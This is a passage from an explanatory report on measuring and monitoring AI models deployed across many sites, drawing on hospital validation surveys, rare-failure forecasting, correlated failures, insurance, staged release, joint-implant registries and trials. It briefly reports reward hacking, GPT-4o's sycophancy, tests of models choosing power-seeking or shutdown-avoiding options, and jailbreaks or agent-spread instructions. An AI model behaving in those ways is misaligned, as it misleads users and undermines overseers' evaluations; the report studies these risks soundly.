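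The number of cases a hospital needs depends on what it wants to rule out. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 cases without a failure, which many small sites will never collect. But a collapse in coverage like the one in the kidney study is easy to detect with ten labelled cases. If coverage has fallen to 25%, there is about a 98% chance that at least five of the ten will not be covered. If coverage is 90%, the chance is about 1 in 600. For a model that predicts a rare event, though, the ten cases may have to be patients who had the event, and finding them could take several hundred admissions.

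A good test result doesn't hold indefinitely. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of four models on 1.83 million records over two and a half years, in which performance declined gradually, most noticeably at one year.

Many hospitals don't do these checks. Bielick and colleagues report that, in a 2023 national survey, 61% of US hospitals with predictive models had evaluated their accuracy on local data and 44% had checked them for bias. Well-resourced hospital systems did these checks significantly more often than rural hospitals and those in deprived areas.

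In the 2024 survey, Everson and colleagues found that 66% of hospitals with predictive models had checked most or all of them for accuracy, and 53% had checked most or all of them for bias. 53% also monitored most or all of them after launch. The questions may have differed between the two years, so these figures aren't clear evidence of improvement. A third of the hospitals did none of the three checks for most of their models, and 28% of that group were already using generative AI.

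If richer hospitals produce most of the local test results, a developer that collects those results will learn least about the sites where nobody tests the model.

Local checks cost money and need people who can analyse the data. Bielick and colleagues accept that a single hospital may never have enough patients to test a model on rare conditions. They suggest that similar hospitals pool their validation data, that vendors supply ready-made testing tools, and that governments fund shared infrastructure. They also question whether hospitals that can't afford to evaluate a model should be using it. Excluding those hospitals would protect patients where the model fails, but it would also withhold a working model from hospitals with few specialists, which may have the most to gain. Vendor-funded silent trials seem a better first step, since even a small one can show that a model fails badly at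 a site.

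## What risks appear only when all sites are counted together?

A model that causes some serious harm once in ten million uses would look safe at almost any site. At a site with 10,000 uses a year, the harm has a 0.1% chance of occurring in a given year, and the first case would take about 1,000 years on average. A fleet of 1,000 such sites has ten million uses a year, so it would average one case a year. The chance of at least one case in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^10,000,000, or 63%. Over three years, the chance is 95%.

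A single operator could reasonably ignore this risk, but the developer has to plan for it. This is partly why aviation also limits the total harm from a whole fleet.

Ordinary testing can't rule out a failure this rare. By the zero-failure formula, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in ten million takes about 30 million tests without a failure, or three years of the whole fleet's traffic. In OpenAI's largest published attempt at realistic testing, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations from four releases, removed the old model's latest reply from each and had a new model write its own. They set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about one reply in 33,000, which is 300 times as common as one in ten million.

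The study's forecasts of known misbehaviours were mostly within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model), which was 21 times as common as forecast. The study left out business accounts and traffic through the developer interface, which most operators use to reach a model.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

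In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, get more information from each test query. A typical test asks the model each question once and records only a pass or a failure. But a model's answers are partly random, so two queries that the model refused may have had very different chances of a harmful answer, such as one in a thousand and one in a billion. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's *elicitation probability*.

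The method estimates the elicitation probability p of every test query and converts it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. It then takes the ten highest scores and plots each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives reason to expect that these points will lie near a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for queries too rare to appear in the test.

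A straight line on this scale means that −log p for the riskiest query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest probability is 1 in 100 million and the highest is 1 in 10,000. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 8 to 4, so it is forecast to halve again with each further tenfold increase in queries.

| Share of queries at least this risky | Elicitation probability | Source |
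|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 3 | Forecast |

A developer could run this test, see no harmful answers, and still expect a large deployment to include a query that produces one a third of the time. The method also forecasts the chance that at least one of n queries, each answered once, produces the behaviour. This chance is 1 minus the product of the (1 − p) terms for all n queries, where p is each query's probability of producing the behaviour. It can be high even if no single query is very risky.

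In the main experiments, for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, an AI model wrote 100,000 queries designed to get instructions for making it. Jones and colleagues used 100, 500 or 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for four Claude models. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. Their forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a bell curve fitted to all the scores.

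The forecasts were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time. If that figure and the average describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction.

Another of their experiments resembles a fleet. A model wrote 100,000 system prompts, each setting up an assistant for a field such as sales or medicine, much as 100,000 operators might. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered multiple-choice questions that included a bad option, such as gaining power or avoiding a shutdown. The researchers tested 100 to 1,000 prompts and used the results to forecast the worst result among as many as 90,000. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, or by 14 when no tested prompt had made the bad option the more likely one. The paper acknowledges that multiple-choice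 answers may be a poor guide to how a model acts in real work.

The deployments in these experiments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests. Ten million uses would be 10,000 times as many as 1,000 tests, and a popular model handles billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues think the line should extend that far, but checking would require millions or billions of queries. They also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and don't study what happens when the distributions differ.

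### Where the forecasts go wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. Their forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low even though the deployment set had only eight times as many prompts as the test set.

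They trace such errors partly to rare kinds of input. If one query in 10,000 is of some unusual kind, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, while ten million uses will include about 1,000. Those 1,000 could all come from one small operator in the fleet. Fitting the line more carefully does not help if the common queries carry little information about the rare ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose fine-tuning the model until the forecasts are accurate. The fine-tuning cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60 in two artificial settings, a maze with traps and a game in which the model guards a password. They warn, however, that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety.

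The chance of a harmful answer also depends on how a request is worded. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a model to reword harmful requests, without trying to trick the model being tested. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering one request harmfully as originally worded, but a 19% chance for the riskiest of 25 rewordings. A test with one phrasing per request would miss this difference, and users at different sites phrase things differently.

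In the same paper, Angell and colleagues estimate elicitation probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the original model would take. They sample answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then correct for the change. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times more likely to give a certain harmful answer, each such answer counts as a thousandth of one. They also report accurate forecasts for unseen queries, but those queries were only about twice as numerous as the test queries and included rewordings of the same requests, so the result is little evidence that forecasts would stay accurate over a long extrapolation.

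*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour in steps, for models that developers offer only through an interface. If 10% of prompts produce a fairly bad response, 10% of those produce a worse one, and 10% of those produce the target behaviour, the overall probability is 0.1%. The method needs as few as 200 queries, but the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues say the results do not estimate deployment rates.

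A high forecast of this kind is a good reason to delay a release, but a low one is weaker evidence of safety, because the test may have lacked the queries that matter.

### When sites fail together

The 63% figure assumes that failures are independent, but sites that run the same model can also fail for the same reason at the same time.

Suppose each of K sites has a probability p of failing in a given year, and let r be the correlation between any two sites' failures. Each site contributes a variance of p(1 − p) to the number of failing sites, and each ordered pair contributes a covariance of r × p(1 − p). There are K(K − 1) such pairs, so the total variance is

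Kp(1 − p) + K(K − 1) × r × p(1 − p) = Kp(1 − p)(1 + (K − 1)r)

The last bracket is the design effect from the discussion of untested sites, with sites in place of cases. For 1,000 sites and a p of 1%:

| Correlation between sites | Average number failing | Standard deviation | Chance that none fail | Chance that 100 or more fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 3 | 0.004% | practically zero |
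| 0.1 | 10 | 32 | about 65% | about 2.6% |
| 1 (all fail together) | 10 | 99 | 99% | 1% |

The two percentages for r = 0.1 come from a beta-binomial model, which makes the extra assumption that all sites share a failure probability that varies from year to year.

In all three rows, each site has a 1% chance of failing, so the per-site guarantees and the expected number of failures across the fleet are the same. To distinguish these fleets, a developer would have to limit the chance of a very bad year, for example by promising at most a 0.1% chance that more than 50 sites fail. Adding sites wouldn't remove the risk, because at a correlation of 0.1 the standard deviation of the number of failures stays at about 3% of the fleet, however large the fleet becomes.

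Correlation between sites also weakens the evidence for the per-site failure rates. If 1,000 independent sites all run for a year without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the yearly rate is below 0.3%. If the sites can only fail together, that year counts as a single observation, and it would be free of failures 99% of the time even if the true rate were 1%.

When errors are correlated across sites, people can't avoid them by going elsewhere. If three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants and their errors are independent, all three reject only one good applicant in 1,000. If they use the same model and it makes the same mistakes at each lender, all three reject one in ten. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) proposes training models to limit the probability that they fail together, as well as each model's own error.

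Shared causes of failure are plausible because the market is concentrated. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. But it also notes that most application developers keep a backup from another provider, and that each provider runs several model families with different weaknesses.

A backup protects well against an outage or a faulty update at one company, but less well against mistakes that models share. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they process information in similar ways. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, the errors of two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than those of two weaker models from the same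 company. If all operators switch to the best available model, the fleet's failures may therefore become more synchronised, even though each operator's failure rate falls.

### Two updates that reached everyone

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and finished the next day. The update made the model too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million active users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

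OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The update was to OpenAI's own product, so the fault reached many users, rather than many operators, within two days. A change to a model behind a developer interface could reach operators in the same way. Anthropic's routing fault, by contrast, affected some platforms far more than others.

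CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 19, 2024 is a precedent from ordinary software. The company's security program runs deep inside Windows, and the update crashed about 8.5 million computers, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines. It disrupted organisations including hospitals and airlines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. Ten days later, about 99% of the program's Windows installations were back online.

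CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a feature added in February that expected 21 inputs when the program supplied only 20. Tests and several live updates didn't expose the mismatch because none of them required a particular value in the 21st field. The July update was the first to check that field, so the program read past the end of its input list and Windows crashed. Months of clean operation on millions of machines had provided no evidence about this fault, because nothing had triggered it on any of them.

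### What staged release can and can't catch

CrowdStrike's remedy was staged release. The developer first sends an update to a small "canary" group, then widens the release in rings, waiting at each one to watch for trouble. If something goes wrong, the developer stops and restores the old version. An update that breaks every site it reaches would then break only the ten canary sites instead of all 1,000. The company also gave customers more control over when they receive these updates, so a cautious hospital can wait until others have tried one.

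A release stage can only catch failures common enough to appear during it. The fleet has about 27,000 uses a day. If 1% of sites get the update for one day, that is about 270 uses, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1.1% of uses. Extending the release to 10% of sites for a week gives about 19,000 uses, enough for the same chance of seeing a failure that occurs about once in 6,400 uses. A failure that occurs once in ten million uses has only a 0.2% chance of appearing in that week.

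Someone also has to recognise the failure. Crashing computers are hard to miss, so testing on a canary group would very probably have stopped the CrowdStrike update. OpenAI tried its GPT-4o update on a small number of users first, and they seemed to like it. Its other evaluations generally looked good, but none that it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of users' positive signals. A slower release with the same measurements might have produced even more positive feedback.

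OpenAI has since said it will block launches over concerns about behaviour, even when user tests look good. It also plans an optional early-testing phase in some cases. Volunteers will find some problems, but they aren't a random sample of users.

Staged rollout doesn't help with a fault that is already present at every site but hasn't yet been triggered. Trout and colleagues list possible triggers, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) that works on every model, or malicious instructions that spread from one AI agent to another. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks, but none has yet caused a major loss. Once such an attack is public, rolling out the fix in slow stages becomes a disadvantage, because the last sites stay exposed until the fix reaches them.

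### Why insurers exclude the shared failure

An insurer's worst-case losses depend on whether sites fail independently or together. Suppose an insurer covers the 1,000 sites, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. Its average payout is $10 million a year in either case. If the sites fail independently, $20 million covers the claims in over 99.8% of years. If they all fail together, each year the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion.

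In late 2025, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the insurance industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring AI agent, but not an upstream failure that causes a thousand losses at once. Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge* reports his remarks and says that AIG, a large US insurer, had proposed AI exclusions to regulators. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use them but wanted the option.

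Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges reinsurance (insurance for insurers), has warned that flaws in widely used models could cause simultaneous losses across industries and countries, and that these losses are hard to model with existing methods (Bolivar, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, summarising its white paper). PYMNTS expects many insurers to add AI exclusions when policies come up for renewal, and reports moves to cap AI losses in cybersecurity policies (*Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*).

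Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for a company that insures AI risks, say insurers now handle these losses mainly by excluding certain shared events, such as large outages at a model provider, and by keeping policy limits low, in the tens of millions of dollars. Much of the existing exposure is "silent", meaning older policies neither include nor exclude AI. They recommend that new policies define what links several claims into one loss, because that can determine whether the claims share one policy limit or each gets its own.

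Insurers might be able to offer more coverage if they had better models of shared failures. For the largest losses, CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law that combines private insurance and an industry fund to pay for nuclear accidents.

Until something like that exists, an operator could be well insured against its own mistakes but uninsured against a failure that starts with the model's developer. After such a failure, it would also be claiming compensation at the same time as hundreds of other operators, from a developer that may not have enough money to pay them all.

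## How does device surveillance separate a faulty product from a troubled hospital?

Device surveillance separates a faulty product from a troubled hospital by comparing each product's results across many hospitals, and each hospital's results with those of others that treated similar patients. Joint registries, the most developed example, record which hip or knee implant each patient received, at which hospital, and whether the patient later needed a *revision* (an operation to remove, replace or add a component).

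An artificial hip resembles a widely deployed AI model in that one manufacturer supplies the same design to many hospitals, and the results depend on the surgeons and patients as well as the design. Suppose one hospital's hip replacements need revision surgery at twice the usual rate. If the hospital fits only implant X and no other hospital uses X, the records can't show whether the implant or the hospital is at fault. The records can separate the two if other hospitals also use X or this hospital also fits implant Y. A high rate for X at every hospital points to the implant, while a high rate for both X and Y at one hospital points to the hospital. Similarly, an operator that uses a single model and sees only its own failures can't tell whether the fault lies in the model or in how the operator uses it.

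### Separate rules for hospitals and implants

Registries watch hospitals and implants separately. The main rules in the UK and Australia are:

| Registry | What it watches | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Hospitals | Revisions above the upper 99.8% control limit | The hospital writes an action plan |
| UK | Implants, Level 1 | More than twice the group's revision rate | The registry reports the implant to the regulator and the manufacturer |
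| UK | Implants, Level 2 | 1.5 times the group's revision rate | The manufacturer gets a warning letter |
| Australia | Implants | More than twice the rate of other implants in the class, and statistically significant | Staff investigate, then a panel decides whether to name the implant |

The UK registry, which doesn't cover Scotland, checks hospitals with a *funnel plot*. Each hospital is a dot whose horizontal position shows how many revisions the registry would expect there, given the patients' age, sex and reason for surgery. Its vertical position shows the ratio of actual to expected revisions. Two curves, the control limits, mark how far chance alone would usually move a hospital from the average. They are further apart for small hospitals than for large ones, which gives the plot its funnel shape. The 99.8% limits are about three standard deviations from the expected number, so a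 hospital with 10 expected revisions can record about 20 before it crosses the upper limit, but one with 100 expected revisions can record only about 130.

In data to February 2026, the National Joint Registry found 11 hospitals above the upper limit for hip revisions over five years and 26 over ten years. Only about one hospital in 1,000 would exceed the limit by chance, so most of these hospitals probably have unusually high rates. But the surgeons aren't necessarily responsible. HQIP's *National Joint Registry (NJR) results guide* (2022), which explains the results to care inspectors, lists the choice of patients, the implant, surgical technique and how readily surgeons decide to revise as possible causes. If concerns remain after the action plan, the registry recommends a review visit by the British Orthopaedic Association. The care regulator also learns of the flag but steps in only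 if the hospital fails to engage.

The registry once judged hospitals on every operation since 2003. It now uses the last five and ten years, which leaves out most operations with implants that manufacturers have since withdrawn. A hospital that bought a faulty hip implant in 2006 therefore no longer gets a poor rating for it.

For implants, the registry counts revisions per 100 prosthesis-years, where a prosthesis-year is one implant in one patient for one year. The Level 1 rule also allows for confidence intervals. If that means the whole 95% interval must be above twice the group's rate, and the group's rate is 0.5 per 100, an implant with 30 revisions in 2,000 prosthesis-years would just qualify. An implant with 15 revisions in 1,000 prosthesis-years would not, because its interval starts at about 0.8, even though both implants have a rate of 1.5 per 100. With data to December 2023, the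 National Joint Registry (2024) was reporting 12 hip stems, 12 hip cups, 34 combinations of the two and 18 knee brands to the regulator. The Level 2 rule appears in a review of registries' methods by de Steiger, Hallstrom and colleagues (2023), *Identification of implant outliers in joint replacement registries*.

Australia's registry first uses a computer to screen for implants with more than twice the revision rate of their class. Zhou, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Data Resource Profile*, give the threshold as twice the class median. Registry staff then adjust for confounding factors such as age and sex, and if the difference is still significant, independent orthopaedic surgeons review the evidence. The panel may decline to name an implant that surgeons use mainly in unusual or complex cases, because comparing it with standard implants would be unfair, according to AOANJRR's *Lay Summary*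 (2025). Hospitals and surgeons receive confidential reports and are not publicly listed.

The Australian lists have been fairly stable. By 2011 the registry had listed 78 implants or combinations (de Steiger, Miller and colleagues, 2013, *Joint registry approach for identification of outlier prostheses*). Five hip implants dropped below the threshold after further analysis. A sixth came off the list and returned a year later, when more data were available.

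These rules helped detect a problem with the ASR hip. The Australian registry identified one version in 2007 and another in 2008, and the UK registry confirmed the problem. The hips came off the market worldwide in 2010, after more than 93,000 patients had received one.

The flags also depend on what counts as failure. Lingard, Frampton and Hooper (2025), in *Do patient-reported outcome scores better identify outlier surgical practice*, compared two measures for 240 knee surgeons in New Zealand. Over ten years, 21 surgeons had high revision rates and 17 had patients with low average scores for pain and function, but only four surgeons were in both groups. New Zealand uses a looser 95% limit, so chance alone would put about six of the 240 surgeons above the upper limit for revisions. The NZOA (2026), the country's orthopaedic association, calls its cut-off for revisions arbitrary.

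### Monitoring 236 hip cups every quarter

If the hospitals that prefer a certain hip replacement cup have more revisions with every cup, that cup will look worse than it is. In *Dynamic early identification of hip replacement implants with high revision rates*, Begun, MacGregor and colleagues (2020) used UK registry data from 2004 to 2012 to test a monitoring method that accounts for this hospital effect.

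The data covered 251,933 hip replacements, 3,431 of which had needed a revision, and 236 cup components, counting each brand and bearing material separately. Begun and colleagues excluded hospital units that did fewer than about one operation a week. They also didn't count revisions within three months of surgery as implant failures, because surgical technique or complications might have caused them.

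Their method is a form of *cumulative sum* monitoring (CUSUM), which keeps a running score for each product so that small excesses add up over time. In a common version, the score for each period is

(actual revisions) × ln(1.5) − (expected revisions) × 0.5

when the aim is to detect a revision rate 1.5 times the normal one. With 10 expected revisions, a quarter with 15 actual revisions adds about 1.1 to the score, and a quarter with 10 subtracts about 0.9. The total never falls below zero, so a long good period can't hide a later problem. An alarm sounds when the score is higher than chance would plausibly explain.

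Each quarter, Begun and colleagues recalculated the expected number of revisions from a control group of popular implants. They adjusted for the patient's age and sex, how the surgeon attached the implant, the size of its head and its materials. They also ran a version with a *random effect* for the hospital unit, an unknown multiplier that raises or lowers the risk of revision for all of that unit's patients. The model estimates how much these multipliers vary between units.

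Testing 236 cups every quarter raises the risk that at least one will trigger a false alarm by chance. The study used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with a/236, the second with 2a/236 and so on, where a is the chosen rate. It then flags every cup up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. This is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. Begun and colleagues set a at 1/160, aiming for about 160 quarters, or 40 years, between false alarms.

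Three cup brands had repeated alarms over a year or more: the Conserve Plus, the ASR and the EP-Fit Plus. The ASR's first alarm came in the last quarter of 2009, and the registry's own first notification followed in April 2010.

The hospital multipliers averaged 1, with a variance of 0.144 (95% confidence interval 0.102 to 0.205) and so a standard deviation of about 0.38. Under the gamma distribution the study assumed, about one unit in ten would have a revision risk more than 1.5 times the average, the same excess the monitor was meant to detect in implants. The real spread may be wider, because the study left out the smallest units.

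Adjusting for differences between hospitals reduced the number of alarms from 43 on 12 cups to 37 on nine, but the same three brands had persistent alarms. Their first alarms moved by at most one quarter, so the adjustment caused little delay in detecting a badly performing product in wide use.

The hospital adjustment had a worse effect in a less clear case, the Biomet M2A-38 cup, with 774 patients. The cup set off two alarms in 2012 without the adjustment and none with it. The registry named it an outlier in 2014, so the unadjusted alarms were probably right. The adjustment probably removed them because, when a few hospital units fit most of a product, the model can attribute the product's failures to those units. The other two cups that lost their alarms had only 32 and 21 patients, and those alarms may have been noise. A monitor that adjusts for site differences can keep a developer from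 blaming a sound product, but it can also delay an alarm about a faulty one.

All of these alarms came late for the patients involved. By the time the ASR first triggered one, at least 1,447 of the study's 1,752 ASR patients had already received the implant. An artificial hip may take years to fail, so no statistical method could have detected the problem before most of them had surgery.

The comparison group can also delay an alarm. The ASR made up 18% of all hip resurfacings in the control group. After it triggered an alarm, Begun and colleagues removed it from that group, and the estimated normal risk for resurfacing fell. Until then, the ASR had been raising the standard rate for its own class. De Steiger and colleagues suggest comparing implants with the best performers instead of the whole class. A developer that compares a new model with the average of its current ones could make the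 same mistake.

### Was it the hospital or the implants?

The Royal Devon and Exeter hospital repeatedly had fewer hip revisions than expected from UK registry data. In *Factors associated with implant survival following total hip replacement surgery*, Evans, Blom and colleagues (2020) asked whether the hospital or its implants explained this. The hospital used the same femoral stem, the Exeter V40, in all routine first hip replacements, so its surgeons weren't choosing stems according to how easy or hard a patient was to treat.

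The study compared 6,230 operations at the hospital with about 659,000 elsewhere. The hospital's revision rate after ten years was 1.7%.

| Operations at other hospitals | Revised within ten years |
|---|---|
| All hip replacements | 2.9% |
| Those with any cemented stem | 2.6% |
| Those with the same stem | 2.3% |

The closest comparison included only operations with the same combinations of stem and cup, and adjusted for age, sex and general health. Over 13.9 years, implants fitted at the hospital lasted an average of 0.02 years longer, or about a week, and the confidence interval included zero. In the adjusted comparison that also included other combinations, the difference was 0.12 years, or about six weeks.

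The surgeons' skill therefore seems to explain little of the hospital's advantage. Eighty-three lead surgeons had operated there, and consultants did 48% of the operations, compared with 83% elsewhere. The study shows that a hospital's place on a funnel plot can reflect the implants it buys, but it was observational and covered one hospital chosen for its good results, so it doesn't show that implants explain most differences between hospitals. Likewise, an operator with few AI failures may have chosen a better model, and other operators could adopt that model more easily than they could match its staff.

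### One brand can hide several products

A brand often covers several sizes, materials and designs. Registry researchers call it *camouflage* when a poor variant's results are hidden among those of better ones. In 2024 the UK regulator warned about only one of the Origin knee's two variants, whose revision rate was at least twice that of comparable implants (MHRA's *Symbios ORIGIN® Posterior Stabilised Patient-Matched Total Knee Replacement Device* (2024)).

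Differences within a product can be much larger than that. MHRA's *Profemur cobalt chrome modular neck hip replacements* (2025) divides UK patients with these hips into three risk groups. In the highest-risk group, 8 of 204 implants had fractured, or 39 per 1,000. The rate was 1.6 per 1,000 among 1,188 moderate-risk implants and zero among 833 in the lowest-risk group. These figures imply an overall rate of about 4.5 per 1,000, which is far too low for the first group and too high for the other two. The MHRA (2025) told hospitals to trace everyone with an affected implant and invite them for review, starting with the highest-risk group. The National Joint Registry can help because it links patients to their implants. According to an archived page of the registry, it can tell hospitals within 48 hours which patients are affected.

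The registry also classifies implants by features such as shape, coating and method of fixation, to find such problems sooner (National Joint Registry's *NJR component database*). An AI registry would need to record at least the model version and the main settings. Each of the four health systems that tested the updated Epic sepsis model had fine-tuned it, so the same name and version number would cover four different products.

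### What safety notices and registries each miss

Manufacturers also issue safety notices when a device needs a correction or recall. For *Safety notices and registry outlier data measure different aspects of safety* (2024), Hoogervorst, Ren and colleagues searched the websites of health ministries and regulators in 13 countries for notices about knee implants still in use. They found 787 notices covering 38 brands and compared those brands with the 35 that registries had flagged. Both lists included 26 of the brands, while 12 had only safety notices and nine had only registry flags.

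A notice can warn of a wrong label or damaged packaging before any patient needs a revision. Manufacturing, packaging and shipping problems accounted for about 43% of the notices, and many such faults would never raise a revision rate. Registries can reveal that an implant wears out early even when nobody has found a defect. Among brands with both a notice and a registry flag, the median ten-year revision risk was 8.2%, compared with 3.8% for those with notices alone. The two kinds of warning may overlap less than they appear to, because a notice and a registry flag can refer to different variants of the same brand.

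That study started from implants with known problems, so it couldn't show how common problems were. Ren, Hoogervorst and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency of safety signals from scientific reports, manufactures, registers, and other sources*, randomly selected 30 hip and knee implants and found published safety signals for 21. Registries had flagged 18, concerns about eight appeared in scientific papers, and regulators' websites had notices about seven. The manufacturers' websites had none. Neither study found that one source consistently gave the earliest warning.

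A registry flag also can't show why an implant fails. Ren and colleagues describe the Continuum hip cup, which the Australian registry flagged for early revisions. A Finnish registry study confirmed the finding, but it took a clinical study to trace the failures to a liner that covered too little of the joint, which let hips dislocate.

### Counting uses as well as failures

Incident reports can't give a failure rate because they count failures but not uses. The number of reports also rises when a device sells well or appears in the news, and falls when busy staff don't file them. Manufacturers must report by law, but clinicians' reports are often voluntary.

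*Active surveillance* avoids this by checking records of all uses as they arrive, without waiting for complaints. In a 2017 study, Frederic Resnic and colleagues used a monitoring system called DELTA to follow the Mynx, a device that seals the artery after a heart procedure through the groin. They matched 73,124 patients in a US national registry who had received the Mynx with similar patients who had received other closure devices. Blood vessel complications affected 1.2% of the Mynx patients and 0.8% of the others. DELTA issued its first alerts within 12 months of data, and a later sample of 48,992 patients confirmed them.

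A single hospital would almost certainly have missed this. Even if it knew the normal rate was exactly 0.8%, it would need about 3,500 uses for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.2% at the usual 5% significance level. At 200 uses a year, that would take nearly 18 years.

Few registries outside orthopaedics look for faulty products in this way. *Quality and Utility of European Cardiovascular and Orthopaedic Registries* (Hoogervorst, Geurkink and colleagues, 2023) found no European heart registry that reported outliers among specific implants.

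Article 88 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to look for and report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects, if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk. Manufacturers compare the new rate with the one they predicted in the device's technical documentation, and choose the statistical method in their own surveillance plan. A manufacturer that predicted a high rate will therefore have less to report. Pooling data across all sales can also hide a problem at one site. In the 1,000-site fleet, if one site's failure rate rose to 20 times the average, the fleet's total would increase by only 1.9%.

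### AI-enabled devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has mostly asked for real-world monitoring of AI-enabled devices instead of requiring it. Its draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that manufacturers plan how to monitor performance after launch and describe that plan when they apply to sell a device. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure real-world performance and detect when it changes. Neither document created a general duty to monitor, though manufacturers must still report deaths and serious injuries.

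The FDA also lets a manufacturer get advance approval for specified changes to a model through a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes each change, how the manufacturer will test it and what risks it might bring. A change may go to every site or adapt the model to just one. If a registry recorded only the product's name, its users couldn't tell the resulting versions apart.

The closest AI equivalent of a joint-replacement registry is the American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry. It collects the results of imaging algorithms from participating sites and compares them with radiologists' reports, so each site can compare its agreement rate with others'. Agreement is a weaker measure than revision surgery, however, because the radiologist may have missed the same tumour as the algorithm, or may have seen the algorithm's answer before writing the report.

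The comparison with implants fails in two ways. First, an artificial hip stays the same after surgery, so a registry can collect years of data on one design, while a developer may replace a model within months, before a rare failure has produced enough cases to trigger an alarm. Pooling results from successive versions would give more cases but could hide a fault introduced in the latest one. Second, a developer can restore an earlier version of a model, whereas replacing a faulty hip requires another operation.

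Second, operators reconfigure models. Implants raise a similar problem, because some fail only in combination with certain other parts. Ren and colleagues found that registries had flagged one hip cup only when surgeons paired it with a certain stem. Begun and colleagues had less success with combinations of cup and head than with single cups, because there were 1,178 combinations and many had few patients. With AI, every operator may write its own instructions, so 1,000 sites could each have a unique combination of model and instructions. Failure counts alone then can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the hospital, just as they couldn't when only one hospital used implant X.

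An AI developer can partly separate a faulty product from a troubled site with an experiment that surgeons can't do. It can run the same test cases through the model twice, once with the site operator's instructions and once with the standard ones. If failures rise only with the operator's instructions, those instructions are the likely cause. If the results match but the site still has more harmful events than other sites, the cause is more likely to be its patients, its staff or the way they use the model's answers.

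## What do clinical trials do when a treatment's effect differs between sites?

Researchers usually design a drug trial to measure one average effect across all its sites. If the average is good enough, a regulator can license the drug even in places where the local results looked bad. Researchers then look for the cause of the difference, and the regulator may set a condition on the drug's use. Researchers and regulators rely on the average mainly because hardly any hospitals, and few countries, enroll enough patients in a trial to prove a benefit on their own.

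### One average from many hospitals

The rules come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards. PMDA, Japan's drug regulator, publishes the text of E9, the ICH guideline on trial statistics. E9 gives two reasons to recruit at many *centres*, which are usually hospitals. One centre might not find enough patients in a reasonable time, and a result from many kinds of hospital is a better guide to the treatment's effect in ordinary use.

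In this invented example, patients at three centres get either an old drug or a new one.

| Centre | Heart attacks on the old drug | Heart attacks on the new drug | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
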